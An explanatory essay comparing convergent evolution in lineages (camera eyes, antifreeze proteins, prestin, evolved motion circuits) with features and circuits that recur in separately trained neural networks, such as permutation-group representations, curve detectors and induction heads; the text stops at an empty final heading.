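# Convergent structures in neural networks and biological evolution

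## What convergence means for lineages and for training runs

In convergent evolution, separate lineages of organisms independently evolve similar features. Something similar happens in artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A training run is one complete training of a network, from its starting weights to its final ones. Each run has a seed, a number that determines its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Runs with different seeds do not influence one another, yet researchers often find similar parts inside the trained networks.

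The wings of birds and bats are a standard biological example of convergence. Both groups descend from four-legged animals that could not fly, and each evolved powered flight on its own. A bat's wing is a membrane stretched over four very long fingers, while a bird's consists of feathers anchored to the forearm and a fused hand. Although the wings evolved separately, both groups inherited the same set of forelimb bones from their common ancestor.

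In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as the two together. They repeated the training with 50 random seeds. The networks they analyzed all used the same general method: convert each reordering into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix of every possible answer. But several different sets of matrices can represent the reorderings, and the runs differed in which sets they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them.

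Cases like these raise three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the two histories reached the same structure, meaning a part with an identifiable function, such as an organ or a component of a network. The second is whether they took the same path, meaning the same sequence of intermediate states. The third is what counts as "the same", and the answers to the first two largely depend on it. Bird and bat wings match as flight surfaces built on a forelimb but differ in anatomy. The permutation networks use the same method but have different matrices.

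### Homology, homoplasy and the dispute over parallel evolution

Biologists classify similarities by origin. Homology is similarity that two organisms inherited from a common ancestor, as with the forelimb bones. Homoplasy is similarity that common descent cannot explain, as with the flight surfaces. One organ can show both at different levels of description.

Anatomists of the late nineteenth century then divided homoplasy into "parallelism", which originally meant that closely related animals had come to look alike, and "convergence", which meant that distantly related ones had. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. The distinction has caused trouble ever since, because nobody has managed to say where "closely related" ends. *A simple conceptual framework and nomenclature* (Cerca) gives the example of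 the three-spined stickleback and the manatee, which have both evolved a reduced pelvis on a common genetic basis. A fish and a mammal are close relatives compared with microbial lineages that separated more than 950 million years ago, though they sound like distant ones.

Cerca prefers to distinguish parallel from convergent evolution by the ancestral trait. Evolution is parallel when similar new traits arise from similar ancestral traits, and convergent when they arise from dissimilar ones. Two plant lineages that both went from yellow flowers to pink would have evolved in parallel; if one had started from a different colour, they would have converged. The rule is clear, but Scossa and colleagues object that it ignores the genes and developmental processes behind the trait, and that for many traits nobody can infer the ancestral state.

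The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called similar traits parallel if homologous mechanisms generate them and convergent if the mechanisms have separate origins. This leaves unclear whether the mechanisms must involve the same mutation, different mutations in the same gene, or merely the same biochemical pathway. Cerca shows that a rule based on shared genes can even group lineages inconsistently. Suppose a trait depends on genes 1 and 2 in lineage A, genes 1 and 3 in lineage B, and genes 3 and 4 in lineage C. A and B share gene 1, and B and C share gene 3, so each pair evolved in parallel. A and C share neither gene, so they converged, although all three lineages have the same trait. Shared mechanisms also don't reliably indicate how closely organisms are related. The same amino acid substitution affects colour in beach mice and mammoths, whereas populations of a single species sometimes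 evolve the same trait through different genes.

Stern (2013) describes a "confusing history of alternative usages" of the terms "parallel evolution" and "convergent evolution", and the proposed remedies differ. Arendt and Reznick (2008) suggested dropping "parallel evolution". *What is parallelism?* rejects four criteria for distinguishing parallelism from convergence, and instead applies "convergence" to observable traits and "parallelism" to genes. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* keeps the older distinction because some genetic studies compare several derived populations with one ancestor, while others compare each population with its own ancestor, and the two designs may give different estimates of how often evolution reuses a gene. Scossa and colleagues use "convergent evolution" for all independent evolution of similar traits, regardless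 of kinship, starting point or mechanism.

The broad usage is convenient for comparisons with neural networks, since networks with separate seeds have no degree of kinship to measure. It requires stating the standard of similarity each time. The finer criteria are still useful as questions about two training runs, such as what state each began in and whether the same mechanism produces their similar behaviour.

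### Climbing fitness and descending loss

Both fields describe change as movement over a landscape. In biology, each possible genotype is a point on a map, and the height at that point is its fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism with that genotype leaves. Mutation scatters offspring over neighbouring points. Those that land higher leave more descendants, so the population tends to move uphill. It also moves by chance, which biologists call drift. It can get stuck on a low peak if every small step leads down, even when a higher peak is nearby. A path is accessible if selection can follow it from the population's current position.

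Machine-learning researchers turned the picture upside down, with fitness "inverted into the loss", as *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) puts it. Each point is a complete set of weights, and its height is the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, each step uses only a random selection of the training data, so the descent is noisy.

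One process tries random changes and the other calculates where to go, which looks like a deep difference. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that in one simple case it is a shallow one. They considered a single network with weights x and loss U(x). At each step a mutation adds an independent random number, with mean zero and variance σ², to every weight. If the loss does not rise, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, the network keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. For small mutations the weights then follow

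dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise,

which is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus noise. The reason is easy to see. Mutations are as likely to point uphill as downhill, but the test removes some of the uphill ones, and removes more of them where the slope is steep. What remains is an average movement down the gradient. The factor of one half is there because the test thins out only the uphill half. With the strictest test, where no rise in loss is allowed, the average movement is still straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

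The equivalence is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero, although simulations of shallow and deep networks came close to it with mutations of ordinary size. It also applies only to a single network that mutates and passes or fails a test. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes with interacting populations, or with mutations that rewire the network, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection in a population of organisms differs from the single-network case at least as much as those schemes do.

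*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further and classes SGD as cumulative selection of weights. To the objection that the variation in SGD is not random, because the gradient biases it, the paper replies that people also control the variation among offspring in selective breeding. This reply is only partly convincing, because a breeder chooses among animals that already differ, whereas SGD produces only one new set of weights at each step. The mathematical result supports the comparison better, since it shows that blind variation with a test can follow the same path on average as a calculated step.

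### Features, circuits and the two forms of universality

Some vocabulary is needed for what sits inside a trained network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either in one neuron or in a direction across many; a curve at a certain angle in an image would be an example. Chughtai and colleagues concede that a satisfying definition is "surprisingly hard" to give. A circuit is a set of connected components that together compute something identifiable. Induction heads, which help a language model to continue a sequence that it has already seen once, belong to a well-known circuit. A representation is the whole pattern of internal activity that a network produces for each input. (Mathematicians also use "representation" for a set of matrices that stands in for a set of operations, as in the permutation task. That is a separate meaning.)

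The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues divide it into two claims. Strong universality means that the same specific features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Weak universality means that all these networks share the same general principles, but each implements them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. If strong universality holds, researchers who reverse-engineer a circuit in one network can expect to find it in every similarly trained network. If only the weak form holds, the circuit shows one of several possible ways to implement the shared principles.

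In the permutation task, the evidence favours the weak form. The researchers trained two kinds of network on seven mathematical groups (including the permutations of five objects), with four seeds each, and the matrix method accounted for all the results. But the 50 runs on permutations of five objects were evidence against the strong form, because different runs learned different sets of matrices. The available sets range from single numbers to six-by-six matrices. The simplest, "sign", records only whether a reordering is odd or even. The runs most often learned "sign" and one of the two four-by-four sets. They learned the other four-by-four set and the two five-by-five sets less often, and never learned the six-by-six set. Most runs ended with two sets, and some ended with more.

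Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor simple sets over complicated ones, but they did not always do so. The four-by-four set that networks learned less often would have given better performance for the same total size of weights. Networks consistently learned "sign" early, but there was no fixed order after that. These results come from small networks on a task with several correct solutions, which makes it easy for strong universality to fail. The researchers did not test large models on practical tasks, where they think there might still be a "periodic table" of universal features from which each network takes its own selection.

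Biologists call this pattern many-to-one mapping. *Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* explains that different genetic trajectories can produce the same observable trait, so lineages that share a trait may not share the genetic changes behind it.

### The path of a lineage and the path of an embryo

"Path" also has two meanings in biology, and researchers have compared training with both. A lineage's evolutionary path runs over many generations, through changes in the inherited genome, and every stage is an organism that had to survive and reproduce. An embryo's developmental path takes place within one lifetime, with one genome. It repeats in each generation, and its early stages do not have to find food or mates.

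Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, compared training to evolution in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She criticized explaining a network from its final state alone. A part of a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training but no longer is. Or it may depend on something that had to develop first, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. She gave an example in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Image classifiers performed better when researchers intervened in training to prevent the formation of neurons that respond almost exclusively to one class, such as cats, although an observer would naturally assume those neurons were essential.

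Saphra's own work shows why a network's final state can mislead about the path it took. She and her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently to new text. Only copies of the networks saved during training could show whether these clusters were two separate end points or whether some runs were just slower to reach the same one. In those copies, the models most central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others crossed over to the better cluster. Saphra adds in the interview that small events early in training can commit a model to a course from which it does not recover, which is a case of path dependence.

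The embryonic comparison comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme begun in 2023 and named after developmental biology. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how a language model's parts respond to slight changes in the data and plots the responses at successive points in training. Over training, the plot comes to resemble a body, with a front-to-back axis, a back-to-belly layering that corresponds to the induction circuit, and a previously unknown "spacing fin" related to counting spaces. Runs with different seeds developed in much the same way.

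This need not conflict with the varied order of learning in the permutation networks, because the two results use different standards. A plot of this kind reduces many measurements to a shape, so two runs could trace similar shapes and still differ in the kind of detail that Chughtai and colleagues recorded.

Training partly resembles both biological development and natural selection. Like development, a training run changes a single object under a fixed procedure. But no earlier selection has encoded the finished structure in that procedure, and each step tends to follow what lowers the loss at that point, which is much closer to how selection works.

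### Where the comparison fails

Saphra herself warns that SGD is "not literally biological evolution". The clearest difference is that natural selection acts on a population of variants, and the size of that population affects the outcome. Scossa and colleagues note that in small populations, drift can overpower selection except where selection on a gene is strong. A training run has only one set of weights, so it involves no competition or mating, and nothing in it corresponds to population size. Its randomness comes from the starting weights and the sampling of data.

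Lineages also differ in the pressures they face. Cerca points out that wings may have evolved in insects, birds, pterodactyls and bats for different reasons, such as escaping predators in one group and hunting better in another. Two runs of the same experiment have the same loss function, so a match between them doesn't show that the same structure would arise under a different objective.

All known life is related, so *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* objects to the common phrase "independent lineages". In its hypothetical example, a species splits in two. Both daughter species stop needing a certain protein, and the gene for it decays separately in each. Later the old conditions return, and selection revives both genes. The two revived proteins would be alike partly because of inheritance and partly because of new selection, and it would be hard to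 say how much each contributed.

Networks trained from separate random seeds have no common ancestor, so nothing they share can be homology. (Two models fine-tuned from one pretrained network do have a common ancestor.) But separately seeded runs often share their data, architecture and objective, and any of these can produce a match. If ten runs that differ only in seed all contain the same circuit, the circuit does not depend on the seed, but it may not appear with other data or another architecture. Researchers can test this by changing one ingredient at a time, which biologists can rarely do with a lineage. The nearest natural equivalent of those ten runs would be ten populations of one fish species released into identical ponds. Comparing networks that have different designs and were trained on different data is more like comparing the eyes of squid and humans.

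## Structures that evolved more than once, and the level at which they match

Biologists can compare two structures by what they do, by their anatomy and cell types, by the genes that build them, and by the sequences of those genes or the proteins they encode. The level at which the structures match differs across four well-studied cases.

| Case | Function | Anatomy and cells | Genes | Protein sequence |
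|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods | Same | Similar chamber and lens; different retina and photoreceptors | Many in common, but not those for the lens proteins | Lens proteins differ |
| Visual circuits of vertebrates and squid | Probably similar | Similar layers in different organs; mostly different cell types | A few shared marker genes | Not compared |
| Antifreeze glycoproteins of Arctic and Antarctic fish | Same | Both circulate in the blood | Separate origins | Nearly the same repeating unit |
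| Prestin in echolocating bats and toothed whales | Same | Same type of inner-ear cell; different organs for sending and receiving sound | Same inherited gene | Several identical changes |

### Camera eyes

Octopus and human eyes each have a single chamber and a lens that focuses an image on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back. The last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye, according to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025), so the two lineages must have evolved such eyes separately.

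The camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) match more closely in their optics than in their tissue. In cephalopods, light falls directly on the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it, whereas in vertebrates it first passes through several layers of other cells. The photoreceptors are also of different types, with the light-sensitive membrane held in stacks of disks in vertebrates and in tiny finger-like projections in cephalopods. The eyes also develop differently. *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye* (Ogura, Ikeo and Gojobori, 2004) notes that the octopus eye forms as the outer skin layer folds inwards. The human eye grows from the tissue that also forms the brain, and it induces the skin above it to make a lens.

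Ogura and colleagues compared the genes active in octopus and human eyes. Of the 1,052 octopus genes they identified that resembled a known protein, 729 (69%) were also active in the human eye, and 1,019 had probably existed in the common ancestor of octopuses and humans. They concluded that this large set of inherited genes may explain why camera eyes evolved twice.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. All cells need many of the same genes to stay alive, so any two tissues will share some of them. As a control, the researchers compared the octopus eye with human connective tissue and found 44 shared genes, against 162 for the human eye in the same database. But the database held more sequences from the human eye than from connective tissue (3,809 against 2,430), and allowing for this reduces the difference from almost fourfold to a little over twofold. The researchers also set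 aside 1,772 octopus sequences that matched no known protein. Genes found only in octopuses would mostly be in that group, so the remaining genes were bound to look ancient.

Jellyfish and their relatives evolved eyes at least nine times. *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes* (Picciani, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared three species whose eyes have separate origins and found that most of the gene activity in the eye-bearing tissue was specific to each lineage, with only a small proportion shared. Eyes that evolved separately therefore do not always share a large set of active genes.

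The genes used in squid and vertebrate eyes differ most clearly in the lens. Its transparent proteins, the crystallins, have different origins in the two groups. One class of squid crystallins descends from an enzyme, glutathione S-transferase. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found 193 copies of the genes for these crystallins, in two clusters in the bobtail squid's genome. *Nautilus*, a cephalopod with an external shell, has a pinhole eye without a lens.

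### The circuit behind the eye

The vertebrate retina contains several types of neuron that process the image before it reaches the brain, but the squid retina contains none. When Gavriouchkina and colleagues measured gene activity in 15,223 individual cells from the squid retina, they found only four retinal cell types, two of which were photoreceptors. The photoreceptors connect directly to the brain's two large optic lobes. A century ago the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal saw that the outer layers of these lobes resembled the inner layers of the vertebrate retina and called them the "deep retina". If he was right, vertebrates and squid evolved similar circuits, vertebrates in the eye and squid in the brain.

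His hypothesis predicted that some cells in the optic lobe would send signals back to the eye, and the squid data support this. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found the signalling molecule FMRF-amide in the retina, but not the RNA that cells need to make it. They found that RNA in two groups of neurons deep in the optic lobe, which suggests that these neurons make the molecule and send it along their fibres to the retina. In vertebrates, horizontal cells also send feedback to the photoreceptors, which allows strongly lit cells to suppress their neighbours. Nobody yet knows whether the squid's feedback has the same effect.

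The cell types match less well. The researchers sorted the cells of the adult squid optic lobe into 26 populations, 22 of them neurons, and compared these with the cells of the chicken retina. Most neurons resembled other neurons from their own species more than their supposed counterparts in the other species. Twelve of the 22 squid neuron populations use dopamine as a signal, which is unusual for a brain. But two others share marker genes with bipolar cells, the vertebrate neurons that relay signals from the photoreceptors. The researchers suggest that the common ancestor already had two types of photoreceptor and two types of neuron, and that each lineage built its own circuit from them. In that case, the circuits would be convergent even though some of their cells were homologous. This is tentative, because similar gene activity does not prove that two cells do the same job, and a catalogue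 of cells does not show how they connect.

### Pax6 and deep homology

Squid and vertebrates share some genes that control the activity of other genes. The best known is *Pax6*. When researchers activated the mouse version in unusual places in a fruit fly's body, the fly grew extra eyes there. *Duplicated Pax6 Gene Expression During Nervous System Development* credits this experiment with helping to establish the idea of a "master control gene". The extra eyes were fly eyes, with many small lenses, so the mouse gene had evidently started a process that the fly's own genes carried out.

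*Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization* describes how discoveries about the gene *Pax6* changed the debate about the origin of eyes. Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr had argued that light-sensitive organs arose separately in many groups. After the discoveries, Walter Gehring and others proposed that all animal eyes descend from a single prototype.

Deep homology offers a way to reconcile these positions. Neil Shubin, Clifford Tabin and Sean Carroll introduced the term in 1997 for organs that evolved separately but develop under the control of regulatory genes inherited from a common ancestor. On this view, the camera eyes of squid and vertebrates evolved independently as image-forming organs, but the gene regulation behind them did not, because both lineages started with some of the same regulatory genes. Whether eyes evolved independently therefore depends on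 which part of the eye is meant.

Cephalopods are an awkward example, however. In *The Pax gene family*, Navet, Buresi and colleagues (2017) followed *Pax6* through the development of the cuttlefish. It was active in the brain, the arms and the tissues around the eye, but they did not detect it in the retina at any stage. An earlier study of the pygmy squid had the same result. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found only slight *Pax6* activity in the photoreceptors of adult bobtail squid, and little overlap between *Pax6* and the other standard genes of eye development. Ogura and colleagues had inferred that octopuses retain the *Pax6* pathway from the presence of a gene that acts further down it, but these later results make that inference much less secure.

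Navet and colleagues list other eyes besides those of cephalopods that develop without *Pax6*, including those of horseshoe crabs and the larval eyes of fruit flies. Some jellyfish use other members of the *Pax* family. Supporters of a single origin can reply that the ancestral eye used *Pax6* and that some lineages later replaced it. Navet and colleagues accept that this may have happened in the cuttlefish, where three other *Pax* genes remain untested in the retina. But if a lineage can stop using a regulatory gene to build an organ, it can also start using one, so finding the same gene in two organs is weak evidence that the organs are homologous. For example, *Pax6* is active in cuttlefish arms, which are not homologous to eyes.

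### Antifreeze proteins: different genes, similar sequence

Polar seawater can be as cold as −1.9 °C, about a degree below the freezing point of most fish's blood. Some polar fish survive because proteins in their blood stick to tiny ice crystals and stop them from growing. The Arctic cod and the notothenioids, a group of Antarctic fish, use almost the same molecule. *Antifreeze glycopeptides* describes it as a sequence of three amino acids (alanine, alanine, threonine) that typically repeats 4 to 55 times, with a particular two-part sugar on each threonine.

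The genes have separate origins. According to *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes*, the cod's gene arose about 3 million years ago from DNA that had not previously coded for a protein. Chen, DeVries and Cheng reported in 1997 that the Antarctic gene came largely from a gene for trypsinogen, the precursor of a digestive enzyme. The Antarctic gene is probably also much older. *On the Origin and Trigger of the Notothenioid Adaptive Radiation* treats antifreeze as the innovation that allowed the Antarctic fish to diversify, which they began to do about 24 million years ago.

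Two unrelated genes could arrive at the same sequence because the task puts little constraint on the protein beyond the spacing of its sugars. The antifreeze effect comes largely from contact between the sugars and the ice, so the protein mainly has to hold the sugars at regular intervals. A short repeating unit is a simple way to do that.

Biologists could easily mistake the history of some other antifreeze proteins for convergence. Three distantly related groups of fish, which separated over 200 million years ago, all have the type II protein. *Origin of an antifreeze protein gene in response to Cenozoic climate change* attributes this to horizontal gene transfer, in which a gene passes from one species to another without ordinary inheritance, rather than to convergence. Type I is also scattered across several groups, but *Helical Antifreeze Proteins Have Independently Evolved in Fishes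 on Four Occasions* concludes that it evolved independently in each of four cases.

### Prestin: the same gene, changed in the same way

Prestin is a protein in the outer hair cells of the inner ear. It changes length in response to voltage, which makes the cells lengthen and shorten, amplifying sound. Experiments on mice that lack prestin suggest that it improves hearing sensitivity by about 40 decibels, according to *From the ultrasonic to the infrared*. All mammals inherited the prestin gene, so its presence in both bats and whales is homology. But several of the protein's amino acids later changed in the same way in echolocating bats and in toothed whales, and these changes are convergent.

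These changes are extensive enough to cause errors when biologists reconstruct family trees. Some echolocating bats are more closely related to fruit bats, most of which do not echolocate, than to other echolocating bats, but a tree based on prestin's amino acids puts the echolocating bats together. *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales* reports a similar error in trees based on the amino acids encoded by three other hearing genes. These trees group echolocating bats with dolphins.

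DNA can show whether such a tree is wrong. Several different DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged. Selection mostly doesn't affect these silent mutations. For the three hearing genes, trees based on silent mutations do not group the echolocators together. If bats and dolphins had exchanged genes, or were closer relatives than biologists think, these trees should group them together too, so selection on the proteins better explains the difference.

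Studies agree less about when the changes happened. *Molecular evolution of toothed whale genes reveals adaptations to echolocating* found the same substitutions as an earlier study at positions 17, 75 and 642 of prestin, but placed them on different branches of the whale family tree.

### Does a shared gene make a case parallel?

Under Gould's rule, prestin would be parallel evolution, because the mechanism is homologous, and the antifreeze glycoproteins would be convergence. Camera eyes would be either, depending on whether one looked at the inherited regulatory genes or the lens proteins.

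Arendt and Reznick wanted to give up the distinction because how closely lineages are related is a poor predictor of whether they use the same mechanism. Brian Leander replied in the same year, 2008, that different kinds of convergence do reflect how distantly lineages are related, so using a single word for all of them loses information. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because close relatives can be more likely to reuse a gene, as Leander's view suggests, and still use different genes in some cases.

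Stern makes a finer distinction that I think is more useful than either label alone, though it applies to genetic changes and not whole traits. He calls evolution "parallel" when similar mutations arise separately in different lineages, and "collateral" when lineages evolve the same trait using a gene variant that both inherited or that one acquired through interbreeding. Prestin is parallel in this sense. In collateral evolution, the variant arises once and is selected repeatedly, so we can learn little from it about how likely the mutation was to arise.

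Every definition based on genes is hard to apply in practice. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* treats genetic mechanism as the ideal way to separate convergent from parallel evolution, but notes that nobody has studied the genetics of most reported cases.

The argument matters beyond terminology because people use repeated evolution as evidence that selection strongly favours a structure. If two lineages began with the same genes, those genes may have made the structure easy to evolve, which could explain the repetition as well as the structure's usefulness does. The Antarctic and Arctic antifreeze genes are better evidence for the power of selection because their starting points had so little in common.

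### Testing whether a resemblance exceeds chance

Two lineages will sometimes acquire the same substitution in a protein for no adaptive reason, because proteins use only 20 amino acids and many positions tolerate only a few of them. The first search of whole genomes for convergence between echolocating mammals identified over 100 genetic loci, but *WGCCRR*, which presents a tool for such searches, reports that later analyses found no genome-wide signal of convergence. The case for prestin survived because laboratory experiments showed that its shared substitutions affect the protein's function. Prestin also ranked among the strongest candidates when *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast* applied a statistical model to 14,509 sets of mammalian protein sequences.

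Casola and Li (2022), in *Beyond RuBisCO*, studied grasses, in which C4 photosynthesis, which is efficient in hot and dry conditions, has evolved about 20 times. In proteins made by the chloroplasts, they counted how often two lineages had changed to the same amino acid at a given position and how often they had changed to different ones. The second count corrects for some lineages changing faster than others. Pairs of C4 lineages showed more convergence than pairs of non-C4 lineages, as expected if C4 photosynthesis affects how these proteins evolve. The excess was statistically significant in two individual proteins.

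For body size and shape, many biologists use measures that C. Tristan Stayton proposed in 2015. Suppose that two lizard lineages, A and B, descend from an ancestor 10 cm long. Lineage A grows to 18 cm and then shrinks to 14. Lineage B shrinks to 8 cm and then grows to 12. The greatest distance between them is 10 cm (18 against 8), and their living members are 2 cm apart. Stayton's first measure, C1, is the proportion of the greatest distance that evolution has since closed:

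C1 = 1 − (present distance ÷ greatest distance) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

C2 is the amount by which the gap between the two lineages closed, 8 cm. C3 divides this by the total change in the two lineages. A changed by 8 + 4 cm and B by 2 + 4 cm, so C3 is 8/18, or about 0.44. C4 divides C2 by the total change in the whole group of related species. C5 counts how many lineages have entered a chosen range of sizes or shapes.

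To interpret a score of 0.8, biologists estimate how often chance would produce it. They simulate random changes in size along the same family tree, perhaps 1,000 times, and calculate C1 for each simulation. If only 20 simulations reach 0.8, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lizards' resemblance, but if 300 do, chance alone could explain it. In real cases the ancestral sizes are usually estimates, which adds uncertainty.

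The original measures can also score lineages as convergent when they have only diverged. Suppose A goes from 10 cm to 11 and then 30, while B stays at 10 and then grows to 26. The gap between them only widens, from nothing to 1 cm and then 4 cm. But Stayton's greatest distance can pair an early member of one lineage with a late member of the other, here 10 cm and 30 cm, so C1 is 1 − 4/20, or 0.8 again. In 2024 Grossnickle and colleagues, including Stayton, published a version that avoids this by comparing lineages only at matching times.

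### Many circuits for detecting motion

Biologists usually have only a handful of separate origins of a structure to compare in living animals. In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) produced as many as they wanted by evolving small artificial brains in a computer.

Each brain had 16 neurons that were either on or off. Two received input, two gave the answer, and the other 12 were free for internal use. Logic gates connected the neurons, and each gate read two neurons and wrote to one. A genome of initially random numbers specified the gates and their connections. The two input neurons acted as neighbouring points on a retina, and each brain saw them at two successive moments. This gave 16 possible patterns, of which three counted as motion in one direction, three as motion in the other, and ten as no motion. Brains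 that classified more patterns correctly left more offspring, whose genomes carried mutations.

The researchers ran 100 separate populations of 100 brains for 10,000 generations (a table in the paper gives 2,000) and took one of the best brains from each. Seventy-five of these classified all 16 patterns correctly, so their function was identical.

The brains' circuits differed. The researchers removed one gate at a time and counted it as essential if the brain then performed worse. The brains had two to ten essential gates, with a mean of 4.82. Most were more complex than the Reichardt detector, a standard model of motion detection in animals, which delays the signal from one point and compares it with the signal from its neighbour. The researchers classified the circuits only by their size and types of gate, so they did not count the distinct designs, but the range of sizes shows that there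 were several. The true number of working gates may be higher, because when two gates back each other up, removing either one does no harm and neither is counted as essential.

The extra complexity may have arisen because the populations started with clumsy designs and could not evolve away from them. To test this, the researchers wrote a simple Reichardt detector by hand and evolved 100 new populations from it. These brains also became more complex, though they already performed perfectly. Most also became less vulnerable to the loss of a gate, so selection for resistance to mutations probably favoured the additional parts. The mutation rate was very high and extra gates carried no fitness penalty, which would encourage this more than most natural environments do.

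All 75 brains must nevertheless retain information about the first input until the second arrives, because no single moment reveals which way something is moving. The task can be solved with different choices of gates. Similarly, the permutation networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained by gradient descent used the same method with different matrices.

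## Features and circuits that recur in separately trained networks

The permutation networks and the evolved motion detectors were small enough for researchers to analyze almost completely. Networks that classify photographs or write text have far too many parts for that, so researchers comparing two of them must choose which parts to compare. Studies that compared different parts have reached very different estimates of how much the networks share.

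### Matching neurons between image classifiers

The simplest part of a network to compare is a single neuron. In an early test, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same design and photographs but different random starting weights. The design resembled AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. The four networks each labelled between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test images correctly. The researchers then recorded how strongly each neuron responded to the test images and looked for pairs of neurons in different networks whose responses rose and fell together, as measured by correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

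The best-matched neurons in the two networks were nearly identical, but many neurons had no close match. In the first layer, 17% of one network's neurons had no match in the other with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

One-to-one matching is a strict standard, however. Suppose one network uses six neurons to represent variations in human faces and another uses five. Both could carry the same information, but at least one of the six would have no partner. To allow for this, Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, where each prediction needed an average of only 4.7 and 2.5 neurons respectively. The networks had apparently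 learned much the same information in those layers but divided it differently among their neurons. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting procedure had failed.

### Curve detectors

Two neurons can have correlated responses even if they detect different features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would often respond to the same photographs. The paper suggests working out what a feature is in one network before looking for it in others.

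Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, another image classifier. Each neuron responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels and prefers curves at a particular angle, and together the neurons cover the full circle of angles. A later article, *Curve Detectors*, adds that a neuron's response fades gradually as the curve turns away from its preferred angle, and that brightness, texture and colour don't affect it. Nobody designed these neurons; they formed while the network was being trained only to label images correctly.

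Olah and colleagues tested their interpretation in seven ways. Images they generated to excite one of the neurons as much as possible contained curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They also examined the weights and found that each curve detector receives most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Its positive weights are arranged in a curve, so it responds when short pieces of curve line up. Simple detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. The researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand in the same pattern, and it behaved much like the original.

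They found curve detectors in four network architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported that a few simple features recurred in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual dataset. But they called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not systematically checked whether the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, formed in many networks.

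All four designs were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image, and this might have explained the match. Later work makes that less likely. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors that also span the range of angles in the second layer of a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and passes information between them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and found that some interpretable dimensions recurred despite differences in design, training objective and data.

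Curves are a favourable case for universality because they are simple and appear in almost every photograph. Olah and colleagues left open whether such low-level features were typical or exceptional.

### How an induction head works

The best-known recurring circuit in language models contains induction heads. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and add to those numbers at each layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to those weights.

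To see how an induction head continues a repeated sequence, take the text "Marta Quill sneezed and Marta", and suppose that each word is one token. The name is invented, so the model cannot have learned in training that "Quill" follows "Marta". It can still predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the token immediately before the current one. This adds to the numbers for "Quill" a record that the preceding token was "Marta". Likewise, "sneezed" receives a record of "Quill", and so on.
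2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final "Marta" with these records. The record stored at "Quill" matches, so the head gives most of its weight to "Quill".
3. The head copies the identity of that token forward, which raises the probability that the model will predict "Quill" next.

The induction head attends to the word after the first "Marta". It can find that word only because an earlier head has recorded which word came before it. The induction head must be in a later layer because it uses the earlier head's output.

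Text often repeats names and phrases, so a circuit like this is useful to almost any language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists recurring attention patterns among the evidence for weak universality.

### Five standards for calling two circuits the same

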